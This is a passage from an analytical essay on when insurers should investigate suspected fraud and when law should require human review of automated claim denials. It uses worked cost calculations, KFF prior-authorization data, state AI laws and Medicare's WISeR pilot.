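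Dionne and colleagues also assume that investigators are always right. Townsend makes the same assumption, as do Müller and colleagues. If investigators miss a fifth of the frauds they examine, investigating a fraudulent claim saves only €1,027 on average, and the threshold rises from 22% to 27%. If they also wrongly accuse 2% of the honest customers they investigate, and each wrongful accusation costs €5,000, the threshold rises to about 34%.

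The €280 covers investigators, lawyers and the unit's overheads, but not the harm to honest customers who wait for their money. Under the best policy, the insurer would investigate about 19,500 honest customers. If each suffered €100 of harm, the total would be nearly €2 million, and including it would raise the threshold to 27% even with perfect investigators. Two other considerations favour more investigation. Some of the overheads may be fixed, and fixed overheads should not affect which claims the unit takes. Müller and colleagues also note that German insurers can charge a proven fraudster for the investigation. If an insurer always recovered that money, it would bear only the cost of investigating honest claims, and the threshold would fall to 18%.

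The model covers people who invent a whole accident, but the most common kind of fraud that British insurers detect is exaggeration. They found 26,900 cases in 2025, according to Association of British Insurers figures reported in LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. Suppose that a customer adds €300 to a genuine loss and claims €1,284. If the insurer only corrects the amount, an investigation saves at most €300, so spending €280 on it is worthwhile only when the insurer is at least 93% sure that the claim is exaggerated. If the insurer can refuse the entire claim, the threshold is 22% again. Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, reports rejecting entire home insurance claims after finding exaggeration. Part of what an insurer saves this way is money it would have owed an honest customer with the same damage, so its gain overstates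 the gain to customers as a whole.

### Investigations that lose money

So far, the value of an investigation has included only the false payment it stops, but investigations also deter fraud. In Dionne and colleagues' model, people differ in their moral cost of fraud, meaning how much dishonesty troubles them. Each person weighs the likely gain from a false claim against this moral cost and the penalty if the insurer finds out. A higher chance of investigation makes a false claim less attractive and deters the people with the most scruples first.

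Deterrence can justify investigating claims below the 22% threshold. Suppose the insurer starts investigating 1,000 claims a year that each have a 15% chance of being fraudulent. The investigations cost €280,000 and stop about €193,000 of false payments, a loss of about €87,000. But they also raise the chance that the insurer investigates any given fraud from 66.7% to 67.1%. Each fraud deterred saves the insurer about €610 on average, since it would have investigated some of these claims and paid the others. The new investigations would therefore break even if they deterred about 143 frauds a year, fewer than four in every thousand of the 40,000 the insurer faces annually.

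Nobody knows whether investigations would deter people from filing fraudulent claims. That depends on how much committing fraud would bother them, which an insurer can't observe, and Dionne and colleagues don't try to measure the deterrent effect. Their main calibration assumes that investigations deter no one, so the €21 million includes no benefit from deterrence.

Deterrence also requires people to have some idea of how often the insurer investigates. If an insurer investigates often but customers don't know it, it may prevent few frauds even if it catches many. Few customers know the true rate, but Dionne and colleagues show that the main results still hold if people form a rough impression from what happened to others.

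Treating claimants harshly could increase fraud. Müller and colleagues cite Viaene and Dedene's finding that policyholders were more likely to commit fraud after a bad experience such as a late payment or an underpayment. If investigations delay many honest claims, some of the claimants may feel entitled to exaggerate their next claim.

### Keeping the promise to investigate

To deter fraud, an insurer has to investigate some claims even though doing so loses money. By the time a claim arrives, the customer has already decided whether to cheat, and if the chance of fraud is 15%, investigating loses €87 on average compared with paying the claim. But if the insurer always paid such claims, customers would eventually learn that they go unchecked.

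For this reason, Dionne and colleagues argue that an insurer should not run its investigation unit as a profit centre. A unit that has to earn more than it spends will not investigate any claim below the 22% threshold, including those where an investigation would lower the insurer's total costs. The insurer should judge the unit by its effect on the total cost of fraud, but that is much harder to measure than the money the unit recovers.

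Bourgeon and Picard examine a different solution, which they call nitpicking. The insurer may reduce its payment on a claim even when an investigation finds no fraud, for instance over a minor fault in the claim. Investigations then save the insurer money whether or not the customer cheated, so it has a reason to carry them out. Bourgeon and Picard find that the reductions should have an upper limit, and that nitpicking can remain worthwhile even if it makes customers less honest. The drawback is that honest customers can receive smaller payments in order to make the insurer's threat to investigate credible.

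Bonuses for investigators cause a related problem. Suppose an investigator earns €100 for each fraud found and can choose between two groups of customers. Investigations find fraud 60% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second. An investigation therefore earns the investigator €60 on average in the first group but only €30 in the second, so the second group will get little attention. Yet under the best policy, success rates generally differ between groups. Dionne and colleagues recommend a larger bonus where success is less likely. In the example, a €200 bonus in the second group would make the two equally attractive.

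Even that solution relies on investigators always being right. An investigator who earns €200 for finding fraud has a reason to find it in doubtful cases, and a stronger reason in the group where most suspects are honest. A fixed salary, with checks on a sample of closed cases, might be safer.

### Paying small claims automatically

Insurers now pay many simple claims with little or no human work. In Australia, Allianz cut processing time for food-spoilage claims under A$500 from about seven days to less than one. Allianz says software prepares such a claim for the final human check in under five minutes. Lemonade reported that its claims-handling expenses fell to a record low of 5%, presumably of premiums, in the second quarter of 2026.

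The threshold c/a is higher for small claims, which can justify paying them without an investigation. If 8% of claims are fraudulent and the insurer has no indication of which ones, a €280 investigation is worth its cost only for claims above €3,500. Automation can make some checks almost free. Comparing a food-spoilage claim with weather records might cost 10 cents. For a $500 claim, that check is worthwhile if it has at least a one in 5,000 chance of exposing a false claim.

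Müller and colleagues point out that an insurer could save money by auditing only claims above a certain size, but that this strategy becomes very ineffective if policyholders, or third parties such as car repair shops, learn the limit. They could then keep false claims just below it. An insurer that advertises payment within seconds for small claims gives them a fairly strong hint about the limit.

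Random investigations of small claims could solve this problem at moderate cost. Suppose that a customer would gain €300 from a false claim but lose €5,700 through prosecution and higher premiums if the insurer caught it. A 5% chance of investigation is enough to remove the expected gain. For a false claim of €1,284, the chance would have to be 18%. Investigating 5% of small claims at €280 each costs an average of €14 per claim. The investigations are worth their cost if, without them, customers would file about five or more false claims for every 100 honest ones. They would also serve as an audit sample.

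### What insurers report

British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to LBC. Aviva identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million, including those at Direct Line, which it bought that year. Allianz UK found over 34,200 cases worth nearly £174 million, according to Insurance Age's *Allianz UK prevents almost £174m in fraud in 2025 record*.

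These totals don't show whether the investigations were worth their cost. To judge that, we would need to know how many investigations there were, what each one cost and how many of the customers investigated were honest. A rising total could also mean either better detection or more fraud. The number of frauds that British insurers detected fell by 2.7% in 2025, while their value rose by 14%.

The average detected fraud was worth £14,300, more than ten times the average claim in the European calibration. If investigating a claim of that size cost £1,000, it would be worthwhile when the probability of fraud exceeded about 7%. An insurer that applied a 22% threshold to all claims would pay many large ones that it should have investigated.

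Counts of alerts are even harder to interpret. PYMNTS reports that a system at Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, generated over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year. If only 50 of those were real frauds, investigating them all would make sense only for claims worth at least 20 times the cost of an investigation.

At Zurich in Britain, software shows the claims handler a rating of how likely fraud is, along with related claims and warnings. The handler decides whether to refer the claim to the fraud team, and a clean rating speeds up payment. This is close to the system in the model, except that a person applies the cut-off. Handlers may apply it inconsistently, but they may also notice things the rating misses.

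### Forged evidence

Fraud indicators work only as long as fraudsters can't hide them, and AI has made some of them much easier to hide. Aviva reports growing numbers of AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor claims, where fraudsters use them to fabricate accident scenes and damage. Zurich's British business found AI-fabricated evidence in about one in five fake claims, according to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*. That figure covers only detected fraud, so it leaves out forgeries that succeeded.

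Dionne and colleagues' model allows for fraudsters who can prevent fraud indicators from appearing. Suppose that visible signs of forgery appear in 30% of fraudulent claims and 3% of honest ones, perhaps because of a bad scan. The likelihood ratio is 10. If half of all fraudsters become able to produce flawless documents, the signs appear in only 15% of fraudulent claims, and the ratio falls to 5. The table shows how this changes the probability of fraud when 8% of claims are fraudulent and the insurer has no other evidence.

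| Fraudsters who can hide the signs | Chance of fraud if signs appear | Chance of fraud if none appear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 30% | 7.1% |
| 80% | 15% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 8% | 8.0% |

Once about two-thirds of fraudsters can hide the signs of fraud, finding those signs is no longer enough to justify a €280 investigation of an average claim. When 90% can hide them, the signs are useless as an indicator. Documents without visible faults also become weaker evidence that a claim is honest, which matters for any system that automatically pays claims that look clean.

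An indicator also becomes weaker when more honest customers show it. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) describes a survey in which 36% of consumers said they would consider digitally altering a claim image or document to strengthen their case. Verisk sells fraud detection to insurers, and people who would consider altering evidence may never do it. But some of these people would have suffered a real loss. Suppose software finds editing in 30% of fraudulent claims. If the share of honest claims with editing rises from 3% to 12% because people brighten their photographs, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. An edited photograph would then be too weak a reason to investigate an average claim.

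Dionne and colleagues prove that a cut-off is still the best policy when fraudsters can manipulate indicators, provided that the insurer recalculates the likelihood ratios to account for the manipulation. This amounts to ranking claims as if they came from a typical fraudster with some ability to hide the evidence. The insurer will still catch fewer frauds for the same number of honest customers investigated than it would without manipulation. They also assume that fraudsters' abilities are fixed and known, but AI tools keep improving.

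Insurers can rely more on evidence that claimants don't supply. One indicator of fraud in the European data was an accident soon after the customer bought the cover. Insurers can check this in their own records, and a fraudster can avoid it only by waiting. According to TechRadar, Zurich combines company registers, credit data, industry intelligence and a register of known insurance fraud to find links between claims. An insurer might find, for example, that the driver, the witness and the repair shop have all appeared together in earlier claims, even if the photograph of the damaged car is convincing.

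AI could also change the cut-off itself. If forgeries fool investigators in a fifth of fraudulent cases, the threshold rises to 27%, as calculated above. But easier forgery could also raise the share of fraudulent claims from 8% to 12%, which would make each claim more suspect to begin with. Together, the two changes would lower the likelihood ratio that justifies an investigation from 3.2 to about 2.7. An insurer would need an audit sample to learn which way its own cut-off should move.

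## Who bears the cost of errors, and when does the law require human review?

An organisation that counts only its own losses will review too few cases if its mistakes mostly hurt other people. Suppose a health insurer's software refuses to pay for a treatment, and the denial has a 10% chance of being wrong. A wrongful denial costs the patient $4,000 in pain, worse health and lost earnings. It costs the insurer only $200 on average, because one wronged patient in 20 wins $4,000 in compensation. A review costs $60 and, we assume for now, always finds the right answer.

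The review is worth $400 to society and $20 to the insurer. The $200 doesn't add to society's loss because it only moves from the insurer to the patient. Review is therefore worth its cost to society if the chance of a wrongful denial is above 1.5%, but to the insurer only if the chance is above 30%. In the earlier formula, the upper end of the deferral band is 0.985 with society's costs and 0.70 with the insurer's, so the insurer will leave every denial between those values to its software.

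Even $200 may be too high. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment also keeps the $1,000, so it ends up $800 better off and would lose money by correcting the mistake, even if reviews were free. The risk of losing customers gives the insurer a reason to correct it, but a patient may not know that the denial was wrong.

### How often patients appeal

American insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. KFF, a health policy research organisation, collected the largest insurers' figures for 2025 in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The table covers non-urgent requests. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the federal insurance programme for older people, Medicaid plans cover people on low incomes, and Marketplace plans are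 ones people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov.

| Type of plan | Requests denied | Appealed denials that the insurer overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Insurers did not have to report how many denials patients appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives that figure for Medicare Advantage in 2024. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests wholly or partly, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The newer success rate of 67% may not reflect a real fall, since it covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests.

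Appeals are even rarer when the patient has already had the treatment. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Patients appealed about 0.3% of these denials, and insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of the denials that were appealed. Few patients then sought an independent review.

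The Medicare Advantage figures mean that insurers reversed about 9% of all their denials in 2024. The share of denials that were wrong would be 9% if every unappealed denial was correct, and 81% if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true share is probably well inside that range, because people tend to appeal when they expect to win. Some reversals also happen because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request.

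### Changing the insurer's costs

If the insurer had to compensate every patient it wronged, a wrongful denial would cost it $4,000, and it would choose the right cases for human review without a law requiring it. It could also find a cheaper way to avoid mistakes, such as better software. But if only one wronged patient in 20 wins compensation, each winner would have to receive $80,000 to give the insurer the same incentive. Such awards are harder to win in the United States for most people insured through a private employer, because a federal statute, ERISA, generally limits them to recovering the benefit itself, not compensation for the harm caused by its denial.

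A fine for each wrongful denial also raises the insurer's loss, by the size of the fine times the chance of getting caught. The gap between the patient's loss and the insurer's is $3,800, so a $5,000 fine would close it only if the regulator caught at least 76% of wrongful denials.

A $5,000 fine for skipping the review is much easier to enforce, because the regulator doesn't have to judge whether the denial was medically right. In the example, a 0.8% chance of getting caught is enough to make a $60 review cheaper than no review. But even a careless review lets the insurer avoid this fine if it satisfies the wording of the law.

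As on social media, appeals correct some mistakes, often late, but give insurers little reason to prevent them. If handling an appeal costs the insurer $300 and 11.5% of wrongly denied patients appeal, appeals add an average of about $35 to what a wrongful denial costs the insurer.

Compulsory review does not change who bears the cost of errors, but it stops the insurer from choosing which denials to review. The insurer must spend $60 on every denial the law covers, which is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is 10% but not when it is tiny. A denial of a duplicate claim might be wrong one time in 1,000, so reviewing it would prevent only $4 of harm on average.

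### What the laws require

Most American laws on human review of automated decisions cover only health insurance denials based on medical necessity, in which the insurer judges that the patient doesn't need the treatment.

| Law or bill | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A doctor or other qualified health professional must decide whether to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | In force since January 2025 |
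| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must individually review denials based on medical necessity, using independent judgment | In force since July 2026 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A qualified person must carry out a review, involving a clinical peer, before AI can issue a denial | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| New Jersey A5494 | AI may not make the final decision to deny a car, home or flood insurance claim | Bill in committee |
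| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Restricts significant decisions made solely by software | In force since May 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platforms may not decide complaints about moderation solely by software | In force for all covered platforms since February 2024 |

Georgia's law explicitly allows insurers to use AI in these decisions but bars AI from overriding the clinical peer's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). Iowa's rules on AI in prior authorization took effect in July 2026, and Texas, Maryland and Nebraska passed limits on AI in health insurance decisions in 2025. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, which leaves out a large share of Americans under 65.

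New Jersey's bill would extend the idea beyond health insurance, with a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. According to CollisionWeek, its only sponsor introduced it on 14 September 2026, and the legislature has not acted on it since. The federal government could also challenge such laws. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to contest state AI laws it considers inconsistent with federal policy.

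Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars companies from using software alone to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. They may do so if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents or if a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result, so review often happens only if the person asks for it. Adding a person at the end doesn't always exempt a company from the article. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

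Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, review also starts with a complaint. Users have at least six months to complain, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the platform's response. Unlike the American insurance laws, Article 20 covers both kinds of error, because people who report a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Small companies are generally exempt.

### Why the insurance laws cover only denials

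An insurer that pays an invalid claim loses its own money, so it has a reason to check doubtful approvals, as the earlier calculations for fraud investigation showed. The loss from a wrongful denial falls mainly on the patient, so the insurer will do too little to prevent it. A rule that requires human review only for denials also lets software approve straightforward requests immediately.

Such a rule makes a denial $60 more expensive than an approval, so an insurer that follows it will pay some invalid claims that are too small to be worth contesting. Customers bear part of that cost through higher premiums. The argument for exempting approvals from review is also weaker if an unnecessary operation could injure the patient, or if taxpayers rather than the insurer pay for it. Both problems arise in Medicare, the federal programme for older people.

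### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Doctors have rarely needed advance approval to treat patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private company uses AI to help review approval requests for certain services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

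According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician must review every denial, but CMS wants software to approve requests automatically where possible. The companies should normally answer within three days. It is less clear how much the AI does in practice. An engineer quoted in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claims that CMS employees make the final decisions.

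By June CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot, according to the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). The most detailed official figures come from internal records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency. EFF says the records show that Virtix, the company responsible for the pilot in Washington, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Health Care Uncovered, a newsletter critical of insurers, puts Virtix's approval rate at 47%. In 2024 CMS approved about 77% of prior authorization requests in traditional Medicare, though mostly for other services.

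Virtix's rate doesn't represent the whole pilot, because Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. Counts of denials from the released records also differ. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months, while *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives 5,944 for two companies.

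The same records show that the companies often missed the three-day target, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. At the University of Washington's four hospitals, approvals that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). The New Jersey and Arizona companies largely blamed a rushed launch, and many of the documented problems involved websites and missing letters. The delays are therefore poor evidence of how long a clinician takes to review a denial.

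How CMS pays the companies could matter more than how fast they review requests. CMS pays them a share of the spending that their denials avert, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. If the share is 20%, the maximum that Terzo reports, denying a $1,000 procedure earns a company $200. Poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to EFF, so a company with low scores would still earn at least $180. It earns nothing if the doctor gets the denial overturned by resubmitting the request or appealing, and it has to pay for handling resubmissions. CMS can also expel a company for poor performance. But a company still profits from a wrongful denial that nobody contests, unless an audit finds it.

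Patients received less of the care that the pilot covers. In the first half of 2026, steroid injections in the six pilot states fell by 15.0% relative to the rest of the country, and use of the other listed services fell by 19.5%, according to a JAMA study described in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The fall in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, as Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports, so the chaotic launch may explain part of it. The study could not determine whether patients had needed the missing care. If some doctors stopped offering these treatments, a rule that clinicians must review denials can't help their patients, because there was no denial to review.

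The pilot is still running. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. But a temporary government funding law expires on 11 December, and Hanson points out that opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot.

### Reviews in name only

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx had flagged treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the denials in batches. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at that speed, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

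Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx is simple sorting software and not AI, that it speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that it doesn't keep anyone from getting care because the patients have already been treated. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had denied their claims without the medical review they were entitled to. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the legal claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge considered only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

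An insurer might prefer such reviews because they cost it less. In the earlier example, a careful review costs $60 and removes the insurer's expected loss of $20. A nominal review costs 50 cents but catches nothing, so the insurer's total expected cost is $20.50. If the law requires only a signature, the insurer saves $39.50 per denial by choosing the nominal review.

### The case against compulsory review

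Critics of WISeR argue that busy clinicians tend to defer to the software, which makes their approval a weak safeguard even when nobody intends it to be superficial, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The experiments on habitual approval described earlier support them. In the example, though, review can be worth its cost to society even if it misses most mistakes. A $60 review that would prevent an average loss of $400 if it caught every mistake breaks even when it catches 15% of them, provided that the reviewer doesn't also overturn many correct denials.

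Compulsory review could be expensive. If each review costs $60, reviewing Medicare Advantage's 4.1 million denials would cost $246 million a year, or about $7.50 per member. Reviewing all 85 million Marketplace denials would cost $5.1 billion. Only 5% of the reasons Marketplace insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity. If the same share of denials did, reviewing only those would cost about $255 million. Limiting the law to medical necessity keeps the cost down but leaves patients unprotected against most other wrongful denials.

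Delay is a weaker objection when the law requires review only of denials. Suppose the review takes 15 days and each day without treatment costs the patient $20. The 10% of patients whom the software would have wrongly refused lose $300 each by waiting, which adds $30 to the average cost of a review. They are still much better off than with an immediate refusal. Delay becomes a serious problem if patients whose requests the software would have approved also have to wait.

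A law can define review more strictly, as Arizona's does by requiring the medical director to use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Violations of such a rule are hard to prove, so a regulator might do better to measure the results. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, and independent doctors re-examine a random 1,000 and find that 100 were wrong. That implies about 10,000 wrongful denials among the 100,000. If the regulator charged the insurer $3,800 for each wrongful denial, the bill would be $38 million, while careful review of every denial would have cost $6 million. The insurer would then have a reason to make its reviews work or replace them with something better.

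### Groups that benefit less

A deferral system can reduce errors overall and still widen the gap between groups, as it did for tweets in African-American English in the hate speech experiment described earlier. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem in models that could abstain from uncertain cases, tested on five image and text datasets. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on the remaining cases, but it could widen the gaps between groups and even lower accuracy for the group the model already served worst. This happens when the model is confidently wrong about that group.

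For example, suppose software issues 1,000 denials in each of two groups of patients, and 100 in each group are wrong. Reviewers check the 300 denials in each group that the software is least sure of and correct every wrongful one. If they see 80 of the first group's wrongful denials but only 30 of the second's, 20 remain in the first group and 70 in the second. Both groups benefit, but review leaves patients in the second group three and a half times as likely to suffer a wrongful denial as patients in the first.

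Reviewing every denial avoids this problem, though the reviewers may also be biased. Relying on appeals may not, because some patients know much less than others about their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, 58% of people with Medicare knew that they could appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, compared with 45% of people with Medicaid and 34% of those with Marketplace plans.

An insurer that minimises its own costs could make these differences worse. Suppose a wrongful denial costs it $800 on average if the patient is likely to sue and $50 if the patient is not. If each denial has a 10% chance of being wrong, a $60 review saves the insurer an average of $80 in the first case and $5 in the second. It will review the first patient's denial but not the second's, even if a wrongful denial would cost either patient $4,000.
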